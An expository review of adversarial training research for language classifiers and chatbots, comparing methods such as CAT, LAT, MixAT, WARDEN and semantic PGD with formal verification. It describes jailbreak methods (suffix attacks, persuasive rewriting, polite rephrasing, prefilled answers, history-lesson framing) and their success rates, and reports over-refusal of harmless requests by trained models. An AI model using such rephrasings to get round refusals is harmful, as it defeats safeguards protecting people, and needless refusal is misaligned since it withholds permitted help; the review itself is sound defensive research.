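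Altinisik and colleagues conclude that robust language models need training on real substitutions, but their results support back-translation at least as strongly. It matched the substitution methods on MR and beat them on IMDb, took about a seventh of the time, and reduced accuracy very little. They suggest that long reviews let back-translation produce more varied texts. They also think that substitutions made during training sometimes change an example's meaning and make its label wrong, which would explain the lower accuracy. None of the attacks changes sentence structure, so the comparison doesn't test most kinds of rewording.

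### Larger perturbations and "friendly" examples

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which gradient-based training did little to stop attacks on text, but their own results are more favourable. On SST-2, BERT classified 32.8% of sentences correctly under TextFooler attacks after ordinary training and 42.7% after FreeLB. On IMDb, the figures were 30.7% and 34.6%. FreeLB++, a later variant that removes the limit on the perturbation's size and takes more steps, reached 50.2% on IMDb with 50 steps, and accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by about a percentage point.

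Much of the disagreement with Altinisik and colleagues may come from the size of the perturbation. A length limit of 0.003 probably keeps every vector far from any other word, while 50 steps with no length limit can move it much farther. The two teams also ran TextFooler under different rules. Zhu and colleagues allowed it to change at most 10% of the words in an IMDb review and required each altered text to stay similar to the original. In their tests, TextFooler succeeded less often even against the ordinary model (66% of the time, compared with 81% for Altinisik and colleagues).

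More steps eventually reduced accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause with a small experiment. They attacked a sentiment classifier with word substitutions, kept the original labels, and trained a new model on the attacked texts alone. It scored only about 15% on ordinary test sentences. When they restored the last word the attack had changed in each text, a model trained on the restored texts scored about 93%. They call these texts "friendly" adversarial examples because they lie near the decision boundary without crossing it, and they conclude that examples that cross the boundary are the ones that reduce accuracy.

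Another possible explanation is that the model learned to read some words the opposite way. The attack puts words that the old classifier treats as unfavourable into favourable reviews, and this model trained only on attacked texts. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 15% has learned something reliably backwards. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, so many attacks probably changed only a word or two, and restoring one word would nearly undo such an attack. The harm mostly disappears when the training set also includes ordinary examples. Accuracy was 92.2% with attacked texts added to the original data and 92.4% without them.

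Friendly examples work well combined with perturbed vectors. Under TextBugger, an attack that changes both characters and words, BERT with ordinary training classified 38.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Friendly examples alone raised this to 44.4%, FreeLB++ with 30 steps alone to 47.4%, and both together to 53.8%. On IMDb, friendly examples with a single gradient step reached 58.3% under TextFooler, more than FreeLB++ reached with 50 steps. Friendly examples need to be generated only once, but the decision boundary moves during training, so some of them will no longer lie near it.

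### Continuous adversarial training in language models

Most recent work on this method concerns chatbots, which have to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. The jailbreaks in these studies include suffix attacks, which append a string of tokens optimised by search, and rewriting attacks, in which a language model rephrases the request, often adding context or persuasion. Rewriting attacks are the closer test of robustness to rewording, although they may change more than the wording.

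An earlier method, R2D2, trained models on suffixes made of real tokens, which took a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the suffixes with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which adds a perturbation to the vector of every token in a harmful request. For models with 7 billion weights, each perturbation was capped at 5% to 7.5% of the length of an average token vector.

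The search takes ten steps, and its target is a particular harmful answer ŷ, which it tries to make as likely as possible. Training then minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where y is a refusal and (x′, y′) is an ordinary request with a good answer. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third, a model could lower the loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary requests and measures the change in each answer's probability against the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far.

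CAT needed 234,000 passes through the network and CAPO 553,000, while R2D2 needed 166 million. The protection carried over well to attacks made of real tokens, but less reliably to rewriting. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced the success rate of the suffix attack GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%, but that of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, only from 90% to 77.5%. On the smaller Phi-3-Mini, CAT left PAIR's success rate at 40%, whereas CAPO reduced it to zero.

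The search for perturbations was essential for these gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG attacks succeeded only 2.5 percentage points less often than before the training. With perturbations, they succeeded 52.5 points less often on the same harmful requests. One search step worked about as well as ten.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training on perturbed vectors helps against attacks on real prompts. It analyses simplified "linear" transformers with an added embedding layer, so that the embeddings can be perturbed as in CAT. It derives a bound on the model's error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the training perturbations get larger. This fits the BERT results, where larger perturbations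 also seemed to protect better. However, a bound for a linear model can't establish how a chatbot will handle a reworded request.

### Refusals that depend on phrasing

While chatting with their own models and with R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the models refused requests phrased as commands but accepted the same requests phrased as polite questions. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same rephrasing also got a dangerous request answered. Harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the form of the sentence predicts the label, much as "are you a" predicts an identity question in the robot data. A model that learns this shortcut refuses harmless commands and answers harmful questions.

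To measure this, they rephrased harmful requests politely. The polite versions succeeded against Mistral-7B 42.5% of the time before CAT and 15% after it. On Zephyr-7B, another open model, the rate fell from 52.5% to zero. The classifier that graded the answers sometimes marked harmful ones as safe, so the true rates may be higher. Even so, these results are direct evidence that embedding perturbations can improve robustness to at least one simple change of wording.

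They also wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of the harmful ones, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process". These are near misses, like "Do you like robots?" in the robot data. R2D2 answered 42.5% of the harmless commands. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% before training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. CAT-trained Mistral answered all of them. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it means the decision boundary has moved past the true edge of the harmful class.

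Standard tests of knowledge can miss over-refusal because they often leave out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message to a chatbot. With that formatting, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions and R2D2 refused 308.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions in sequence. The function h turns a text into hidden vectors, and k turns those into an answer. The search perturbs the hidden vectors to make a harmful answer ŷ likely,

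δ = the perturbation that minimises ℓ(k(h(x) + δ), ŷ),

and training then makes the model refuse despite the perturbation. They expected this to work better than perturbing the input because hidden layers represent text more abstractly. If two wordings of a request lead to similar hidden vectors, a perturbation there could stand in for changes of wording that no small shift in the token vectors could reach.

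They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit and only at the positions of the request, and combined this with embedding perturbations as in CAT. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs, alongside those for ordinary refusal training on the same kind of data.

| Measure (%) | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer perturbations |
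|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting) succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| GCG (suffix) succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Starting the model's answer for it succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training without perturbations made suffix attacks much less successful but rewriting attacks somewhat more successful. Adding perturbations lowered the success rates of both. This comparison can't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings, because both changed at once. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone on Llama-2-7B, and found that perturbing both made the model more robust on average. Perturbing both took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, but over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

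In manual tests, they found that the trained Llama-3 could still be made to answer a request by phrasing it as a question about a history lesson, so at least some new wordings still worked. They describe the method as sensitive to the choice of layers and the perturbation size. Their explanation is that it removes the circuitry behind the behaviour, which they consider supported but not confirmed.

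### Centring the search on rewordings

Continuous training had been weakest against rewriting attacks. *MixAT* (2025) addresses this by moving the centre of the ball. Let R(x) be a set of rewordings of a harmful request x. The allowed region is then

{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε},

so the search starts from a real rewording and perturbs its vectors. A language model writes the rewordings with 40 strategies of persuasion. Half the training batches use them and half use the plain request.

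The comparison includes CAT, which trains on perturbations but no rewordings, and a version that trains on rewordings but no perturbations. That version draws its rewordings at random, so it is close to ordinary data augmentation. DualAT uses both, but in separate batches. In the table, "trained style" means rewordings made with the persuasion strategies, and PAIR is a rewriting attack that none of the versions trained on. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks succeeded. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests written to detect over-refusal.

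| Model and training | Trained style (%) | PAIR (%) | GCG (%) | Any attack (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 60.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
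| CAT | 27.5 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Rewordings only | 35.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 100 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

Of these studies, MixAT provides the best evidence of robustness to wordings outside the training set, because PAIR's success rate fell almost to zero on both models. TAP, another rewriting attack not used in training, never succeeded against either. On Qwen, training on rewordings alone hardly helped against PAIR and training on perturbations alone helped only partly, so the large gain required both.

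However, MixAT-trained Qwen refused more than half of the harmless requests on XSTest, and the MixAT versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered only about 40%. These models still answered 85% or more of Xhonneux and colleagues' simpler harmless commands, so they probably erred mostly on requests that look more like harmful ones. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that refuses anything resembling a harmful request will also refuse rewritten versions of it.

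But refusing more requests can't explain the whole gain, because on both models in the table, MixAT answered more harmless requests than CAT did and was much harder to attack. Its boundary must therefore separate harmful from harmless requests somewhat better than CAT's, even if MixAT still refuses too many harmless ones.

Training also has to repeat the search for adversarial examples as the model changes. In MixAT, generating all the examples in advance, using Llama-3-8B before adversarial training, raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%. This matches the earlier argument that a stored worst point stops being the worst once the weights change.

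Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT, $8 for LAT and an estimated $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT partly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding suffix attacks to the training mix reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr to 2.5%, but raised the cost to $80 and lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 74% to 56%.

With only 40 harmful requests, each one changes a rate by 2.5 points, and differences in the test procedure affect it even more. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 at least 40% of the time in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests but 7.5% of the time in *MixAT*. The released LAT version of Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' evaluation but 63.6% of those in XSTest. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in their evaluation to imitate harmful ones, and these were evidently much easier to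 recognise as harmless than XSTest's.

### Giving the hardest examples more weight

All the methods so far average the loss over the training examples, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change the average and leave the search alone. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the mean of the losses L with

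s · ln(mean of e^(L/s)),

plus a term that helps to set s during training. If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary mean is 2. With s = 10 the formula gives 2.05, and the harder request gets 55% of the weight in the update. With s = 1 it gives 2.43, and the harder request gets 88%. As s approaches zero, only the hardest request counts.

Adding WARDEN helped most where attacks still often succeeded against the original method. On Mistral-7B, adding it to CAPO reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%, and adding it to CAT reduced the rate from 10% to 5.6%. On Zephyr, adding it to MixAT reduced the rate from 1.25% to zero. The attacks were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, automatically generated jailbreaks, and suffixes. The tests did not include PAIR or the persuasive rewordings from *MixAT*, so they provide little evidence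 about robustness to new wordings of the same request.

WARDEN added little computation to training, but it could increase over-refusal. One version of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT and WARDEN blocked every attack but answered only 65% of the simple harmless commands. Another version recomputed s at every step instead of learning it gradually. It reduced attack success only from 6.25% to 4.5%, but stayed about as useful as the model trained with CAT alone.

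## How semantic PGD works

MixAT starts its search at a real rewording but searches a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. Semantic PGD uses rewordings to set the shape of the region as well. Casadio and colleagues, who published the method in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025, alter a sentence in several ways, draw a box around the embeddings of all the versions, and run PGD inside it. The search is almost the same as in ordinary PGD, so the method depends mostly on how well the box is drawn.

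An earlier paper, *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), describes a Python library that carries out each stage, from altering the sentences to proving properties of the trained network. A developer can replace one stage, such as the embedding function, without changing the others. In 2024 the team used the library to contribute the first language benchmark to VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks.

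### From a sentence to a box

The first stage alters the sentence at the character and word levels. At the character level, a program inserts, deletes, repeats or swaps characters, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard, but never changes the first or last character of a word. This turns "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a ronot?" At the word level, it deletes or repeats a word, reorders neighbouring words, negates a verb, or changes the verb's tense or number, as in "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" Most of these alterations imitate mistakes rather than deliberate rephrasing.

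A language model makes the sentence-level changes. In the main experiments, Casadio and colleagues used Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2, and only on the medical queries. Polyjuice's developers built it to generate counterfactuals in general, not just paraphrases, so its changes won't always preserve the meaning.

Each region uses the original sentence and its altered versions, five for a character-level region and six for a word-level region. Casadio and colleagues draw regions only around identity questions and medical queries. The opposite class in each dataset contains everything else, so its examples don't share a meaning that a region could capture.

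The second stage embeds every version. ANTONIO uses Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, which returns 384 numbers per sentence. Principal component analysis can then reduce these to the few combinations that vary most across sentences, and the classifier in the main experiments takes 30 of these combinations as input. Using fewer dimensions speeds up training and verification and makes the verifier's approximations tighter.

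The third stage rotates the axes. Let X be a table with one embedded sentence per row. Singular value decomposition writes it as

X = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extends along them. Multiplying X by V gives each sentence's position along these directions. Distances between sentences stay the same, but a box along the new axes can fit much more closely.

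For example, suppose four embeddings are at (0, 0), (2, 2), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). Along the original axes, the smallest box around them is 2 by 2, with an area of 4. The points lie close to a diagonal, so the decomposition makes the diagonal its first direction. Along the new axes, the box is 2.83 by 0.28, with an area of 0.8. In 30 dimensions, the reduction in volume can be much greater. However, ANTONIO applies one rotation to the whole dataset, so the new axes may fit the general spread of the data better than the spread of any one sentence's rewordings.

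The last stage takes the smallest value aⱼ and the largest value bⱼ that the versions reach on each axis j. The region is

H = all x with aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ on every axis j.

This shape is called a hyper-rectangle. An ε-cube is a hyper-rectangle whose sides all have length 2ε and whose centre is the original sentence. In a semantic subspace, the sides can differ greatly in length, and the original sentence can lie on the edge.

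### Why not a tighter shape?

A box includes a lot of space that no version of the sentence comes near. The tightest alternative is the convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. It consists of all their weighted averages:

Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Casadio and colleagues rule out the hull because the time needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. A hull around all 3,400 identity questions in 30 dimensions would take about 10⁵³ operations. Faster methods compute a shape inside the hull, but that shape is so small that it contains almost no sentence embeddings.

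The objection is weaker for the versions of a single sentence, because a search could work directly with the weights λᵢ, and seven versions need only seven weights. But seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and the embedding of a new rewording would almost never fall in it. A box usually has some width on every axis, so it can contain the embeddings of rewordings that nobody generated.

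The drawback of a box is that each corner combines extreme values that may come from different rewordings. Zonotopes, which are shapes formed by stretching a central point along chosen directions, would be a compromise. Casadio and colleagues chose boxes because every verifier supports them, while the most precise verifiers don't support zonotopes.

### The search inside the box

The search repeats the step

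x′ ← Π( x + γ ∘ sign(∇ℓ) ).

Ordinary PGD uses one step size for all axes. Here γ is a list with one step size per axis, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The projection Π moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the bound it passed, aⱼ or bⱼ.

Each axis needs its own step size because a box might be 0.5 wide on one axis and 0.01 wide on another. A step of 0.05 would cross the narrow side in a single move, so the search could only jump between its two walls. A step of 0.001 would suit the narrow side but take 500 steps to cross the wide one. Making each step a fixed fraction of the box's width on that axis avoids both problems.

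In every pass through the training data, PGD looks for a new worst point x* in each box, and training minimises the ordinary loss together with the loss at that point:

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x*), y).

Training only has to update the worst point as the classifier changes. The rewordings, their embeddings and the boxes stay fixed, so training needs no language model and no search among words. Semantic PGD therefore takes much less compute than generating harmful substitutions during training, but a box never grows to include wordings that its generator failed to produce.

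### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. An identity question is at (1, 1), and its two rewordings are at (1.4, 0.95) and (0.9, 1.1). The classifier recognises an identity question when

g(x) = 2.4 − x₁ − x₂

is positive. The original scores 0.4 and the rewordings score 0.05 and 0.4, so the classifier gets all three right. Data augmentation with these rewordings would find no error.

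The box runs from 0.9 to 1.4 on the first axis and from 0.95 to 1.1 on the second, so its area is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. An ε-cube with the same area, centered at (1, 1), has sides of about 0.274, so ε is about 0.137. The worst point of the cube is its upper right corner, at about (1.14, 1.14), where the score is still 0.13, so ordinary PGD would find no error either.

Semantic PGD finds a point in the box on the wrong side of the boundary. The score falls as either coordinate rises, so the search increases both. With steps of a quarter of the box's width along each axis, 0.125 and 0.0375, it goes from (1, 1) to (1.125, 1.0375) and then to (1.25, 1.075). The third step would leave the box on the second axis, so the projection puts the point at (1.375, 1.1). The fourth step reaches the corner at (1.4, 1.1), where the score is 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1. About 7% of the box lies on the wrong side of the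 boundary.

Training on a point can move the boundary even if the classifier already labels that point correctly, because the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), keeps falling as the score rises. The table shows how one update on each method's worst point, with a learning rate of 0.1, affects the corner.

| Points considered | Worst point | Score there | Score at (1.4, 1.1) after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
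| The sentence and its rewordings | (1.4, 0.95) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| ε-cube of equal area | (1.14, 1.14) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Box around the rewordings | (1.4, 1.1) | −0.10 | 0.12 |

All three updates move the corner to the correct side of the boundary. Semantic PGD gives it the widest margin, though the advantage over augmentation is modest in this small example. In actual training, examples of the other class push the boundary back, and a method that never trains on the corner might leave it on the wrong side.

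It is also unclear whether the corner needed correcting. Its first number comes from one rewording and its second from the other. Embeddings don't combine changes neatly, so if one rewording had a typo and the other a different word order, a sentence with both changes might not land near the corner. The corner may match no sentence, and it lies outside the convex hull of the three versions, while the lowest score inside that hull is 0.05. If the nearest real sentence belongs to the other class, the update makes the classifier worse.

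### Measuring the regions

Casadio and colleagues judge a set of regions by two numbers. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the network assigns the intended class to every point:

verifiability = (number of regions proved) / (number of regions).

Generalisability is the share of new rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. If T is the set of those embeddings and S₁, …, Sₗ are the regions, then

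generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |T|.

It depends only on the regions and the rewordings, so retraining the classifier does not change it.

In the worked example, a verifier could verify the cube but not the box. If two new rewordings land at (1.2, 1.0) and (1.05, 1.08), the box contains both but the cube contains only the second. The cube then has 100% verifiability and 50% generalisability, while the box has 0% verifiability and 100% generalisability.

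Proving something about infinitely many points takes specialised software. The hidden units of this classifier compute max(0, z), whose graph bends at zero. ERAN, the first verifier they used, approximates this graph by enclosing it between straight lines, then carries the resulting limits through the network. These limits are tighter than those from interval bound propagation. Any proof ERAN finds is valid, but if it fails to find one, the region may contain an error or the limits may be too loose.

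Marabou is a complete verifier: given enough time, it either proves that the network classifies every point in the region correctly or finds a point that the network gets wrong. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and an exact answer is easy to compute. With 128 hidden units there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of states, so Marabou first computes limits on z that fix the state of many units, then considers both cases only for the rest.

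Neither program can handle a whole language model. Casadio and colleagues estimate that even the most capable verifier can handle only networks with up to tens of millions of weights, and BERT has about 110 million. They verify only the small classifier and treat the embedding function as given. They propose using the classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot, where it would send identity questions to a system with fixed answers.

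### Results before robust training

The table shows results for classifiers with ordinary training. Casadio and colleagues measured generalisability on the 144,500 rewordings of the identity questions described earlier and on 11,209 rewordings of the medical queries. A dash means they give no figure for that combination.

| Data and regions | Average volume | Verified by ERAN (%) | Verified by Marabou (%) | New rewordings inside (%) |
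|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67 | – | 1.95 |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Robot: character-level | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.87 | 4.88 | – |
| Robot: word-level | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Robot: one box for the class | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00 | – | 50.91 |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86 | – | 0.09 |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
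| Medical: character-level | 7.7 × 10⁻³¹ | 39.71 | 64.03 | – |
| Medical: Polyjuice | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |
| Medical: one box for the class | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | – | 37.13 |

The proportion of regions proved safe depends heavily on the verifier. For the same network, ERAN proved 1.80% of the word-level regions in the robot data safe, while Marabou proved 11.69%, so ERAN's approximation failed on most of the regions that were in fact safe. Unless Marabou ran out of time, each of the remaining 88% contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong.

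Some of those points probably correspond to real sentences. In a further experiment that added rephrasings by Vicuna, an ordinarily trained classifier recognised 91% of the original identity questions in the test set but only 72% of the altered ones. Other points may have no sentence nearby, like the corner in the worked example. We can't tell from Marabou's answer which kind of point it has found, because nobody can turn the point back into text.

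The medical regions were much easier to verify. The robot data contains many near misses, such as "Are you a liar", which force the boundary to pass close to the identity questions. Medical and non-medical queries usually differ in subject, which probably leaves more space between them.

### The trade-off between proof and coverage

Enlarging the cubes around the same sentences may raise generalisability but lower verifiability. A larger cube contains the smaller one, so it holds every rewording and every misclassified point that the smaller one held, and perhaps more. Enlarging the cubes therefore cannot lower generalisability or make an unsafe region safe.

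The trade-off is steep. The larger cubes in the table contain far more identity rewordings than the smaller ones, but ERAN could not verify any of the larger cubes. Casadio and colleagues call the proofs for very small regions "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

Larger regions fail for the same reason. The largest one tested starts as a single box around the whole class. To exclude each sentence of the other class, an algorithm moves one wall of the box just past that sentence, choosing the wall that cuts off the fewest sentences of the box's own class. The final box holds 50.91% of the new identity rewordings, only about three percentage points more than the word-level regions, and ERAN can't verify it. Splitting the class into 50 to 250 clusters, each with its own box, made the boxes smaller, but ERAN still verified at most 1.33% of them in the robot data and 4.08% in the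 medical data.

Together, the word-level regions fill only about 6 × 10⁻²¹ percent of the box that encloses the whole robot dataset, yet their coverage is 47.67%. The volume is so small largely because the space has 30 dimensions. A cube with the average volume of a word-level region would have sides of about 0.10, compared with about 0.72 for a cube with the volume of the box. Each side is about a seventh as long, and raising that ratio to the 30th power gives a tiny fraction.

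### Size or shape?

Semantic subspaces had higher verifiability and generalisability than cubes of similar average volume. In the robot data, Marabou verified 11.69% of the word-level regions and 1.79% of the cubes with ε = 0.05, and the word-level regions also contained more new rewordings. For medical queries, the Polyjuice regions were clearly more verifiable than the cubes, but their generalisability was almost the same, at 28.74% against 28.49%. Casadio and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a suitable size and the rest to a more precise shape.

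The earlier formula for a linear classifier shows how shape could matter. When each axis has its own width, the worst corner scores lower than the centre of the box by

Σ |wⱼ| · (half the width on axis j).

A box with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.05 has the same area as a square with half-widths of 0.1. If the classifier's weights are (1, 4), the score can fall by up to 0.4 in the box and 0.5 in the square, so the box is easier to verify. If the weights are (4, 1), the score can fall by up to 0.85 in the box and 0.5 in the square. A box around rewordings therefore helps when the rewordings vary mainly in directions that have little effect on the classifier's score. If the classifier reacts strongly to typos or word order, the same box is rightly harder to verify.

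The word-level regions and the cubes are only roughly matched in size, even though their average volumes are similar. In 30 dimensions, a box that is 17% wider on every axis has about 100 times the volume, so a few large boxes can dominate an average. A typical word-level region may therefore be much smaller than the cube it is compared with, and some of its advantage in verifiability would then come from its size. Comparing each region with a cube of the same volume would control for size better.

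The generalisability test may also favour word-level regions because it uses the same kinds of word changes that define them. Some of these changes allow little choice. There are few ways to negate "Are you a robot?" or put it in the past tense, so some "new" rewordings may repeat sentences already used to set the boundaries of the box. The test for the medical data likewise includes Polyjuice rewordings. A test with sentences written by people would better measure how many unseen wordings the regions contain.

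The 47.67% also includes rewordings inside regions that Marabou could not verify, and only the rewordings in verified regions have a guarantee. Casadio and colleagues counted the guaranteed rewordings separately in the experiment with Vicuna, where they built each region from up to 16 character-, word- and sentence-level changes. With ordinary training, Marabou verified 2.56% of the robot regions, and these held 2.85% of the rewordings. For medical queries, the figures were 58.71% and 58.82%. The two shares are probably so close because the rewordings in this test were the ones used to build the regions, so each verified region contained its own.

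A chatbot's designers could therefore give guarantees for very few identity questions with an ordinarily trained classifier, whichever regions they chose. Robust training with semantic PGD on the word-level regions raised the share that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12%.

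## What makes robust training succeed: extra examples, worst cases or semantic knowledge

Ordinary PGD, searching plain cubes with ε = 0.05, raised the share of verified word-level regions from 11.69% to 41.93%, almost as far as semantic PGD did. So most of the improvement on those regions needed no information about rewordings. That information mattered much more for some other regions, and Casadio and colleagues published enough detail to identify them.

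### The four conditions

They trained the same small network on the robot questions and the medical queries in four ways:

- Ordinary training used only the original sentences.
- Data augmentation added altered copies of every identity question or medical query. There were five character-level copies per sentence, six word-level copies (robot data only) or five Polyjuice copies (medical data only).
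- Ordinary PGD searched a cube with ε = 0.05 around each of the same sentences.
- Semantic PGD searched a box around each sentence and its altered versions, using the same kinds of alteration as augmentation.

This is a two-by-two design. Ordinary PGD adds a search without rewordings, augmentation adds rewordings without a search, and semantic PGD adds both.

The methods differ little in accuracy on the original test sentences. All twelve classifiers scored between 92.2% and 95.1%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points over five training runs. PGD lowered accuracy by a little over one point on the robot data. On the medical data, two of the three classifiers trained with PGD were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, whereas image classifiers usually lose several points. The classifier trained with word-level augmentation was the most accurate on the robot data, at 94.6%,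 but it was also the hardest for Marabou to verify.

Verifiability differs far more. The table gives the percentage of regions that Marabou verified. The augmentation figures are for the classifier trained on the same kind of alteration as the regions. The semantic PGD figures are for the training boxes that gave the best result, which were Polyjuice boxes for the medical data and word-level boxes for the robot data.

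| Regions | Ordinary training | Augmentation | PGD in ε-cubes | Semantic PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: character-level | 64.03 | 37.05 | 79.32 | 81.94 |
| Medical: Polyjuice | 61.57 | 38.22 | 66.22 | 82.24 |
| Robot: word-level | 11.69 | 11.30 | 41.93 | 45.12 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that robust training succeeds mainly because of knowledge of semantic subspaces, rather than extra examples or worst-case search in general. They add that more sophisticated rewordings make the trained network more verifiable, and that Polyjuice works best. They are more cautious in their detailed discussion, where they say that no single kind of region is always best, that cubes sometimes beat the more precise boxes, and that the improvement across all the regions is due to their similar sizes.

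### Splitting the gain

Semantic PGD differs from ordinary training in two ways, so we can't tell from its total gain which one mattered. Ordinary PGD has only one of these differences. The next table therefore splits each gain into the part that came from searching cubes and the further part that came from searching boxes. It includes every pairing of these regions with the boxes used in training, and all figures are percentage points under Marabou.

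| Regions verified | Boxes searched in training | Gain from searching cubes | Further gain from searching boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: character-level | Polyjuice | 15.3 | 2.6 |
| Medical: character-level | Character-level | 15.3 | −1.7 |
| Medical: Polyjuice | Polyjuice | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| Medical: Polyjuice | Character-level | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| Robot: word-level | Word-level | 30.2 | 3.2 |
| Robot: word-level | Character-level | 30.2 | 0.0 |
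| Robot: character-level | Character-level | 17.1 | 8.4 |
| Robot: character-level | Word-level | 17.1 | 3.8 |

With the best boxes, searching cubes accounts for about 85% of the total gain on the medical character-level regions and 90% on the robot word-level regions, but only 22% on the Polyjuice regions. The claim that semantic knowledge plays the key role therefore fits the Polyjuice result in the first table but fits the other two poorly.

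The second row is especially hard to reconcile with that claim. The network had trained inside the same boxes that Marabou then tried to verify, yet it did worse than a network trained on cubes. Casadio and colleagues also split the character-level changes into deletion, insertion, repetition, replacement and swapping, and cube training beat character-level boxes on all five by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

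The fourth row is better evidence for the semantic explanation. The character-level boxes have a slightly smaller average volume than the cubes, so size doesn't obviously explain why the share of Polyjuice regions verified was 10.4 points higher after training on the boxes. The boxes presumably extend in some directions that the Polyjuice rewordings also take. Average volumes are only a rough guide, but this row comes closest to a comparison at equal size.

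Rewordings had opposite effects depending on whether training included a search. On the Polyjuice regions, adding Polyjuice rewordings lowered verifiability by 23.4 points without a search (augmentation compared with ordinary training) and raised it by 16.0 points with one (semantic PGD compared with ordinary PGD). The search helped with or without rewordings, and under Marabou it raised verifiability for every kind of region and rewording tested. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the search, which rewordings sometimes made more effective.

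### Augmentation and the number of examples

Augmentation did much worse than PGD, which counts against the extra-examples explanation, and on the medical data it did worse than no robust training. Casadio and colleagues state that augmentation decreases verifiability, but in their own results on the robot data, character-level augmentation raised the share that Marabou verified by 2.2 to 6.0 points for all seven kinds of semantic region. These gains are small next to those from PGD, and ERAN, the less precise verifier, found decreases for the same network.

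The drop on the medical data is surprising because the added copies all belonged to one class. Five copies of every medical query made that class six times as large. One would expect this to push the boundary away from the medical queries and make the regions around them easier to verify.

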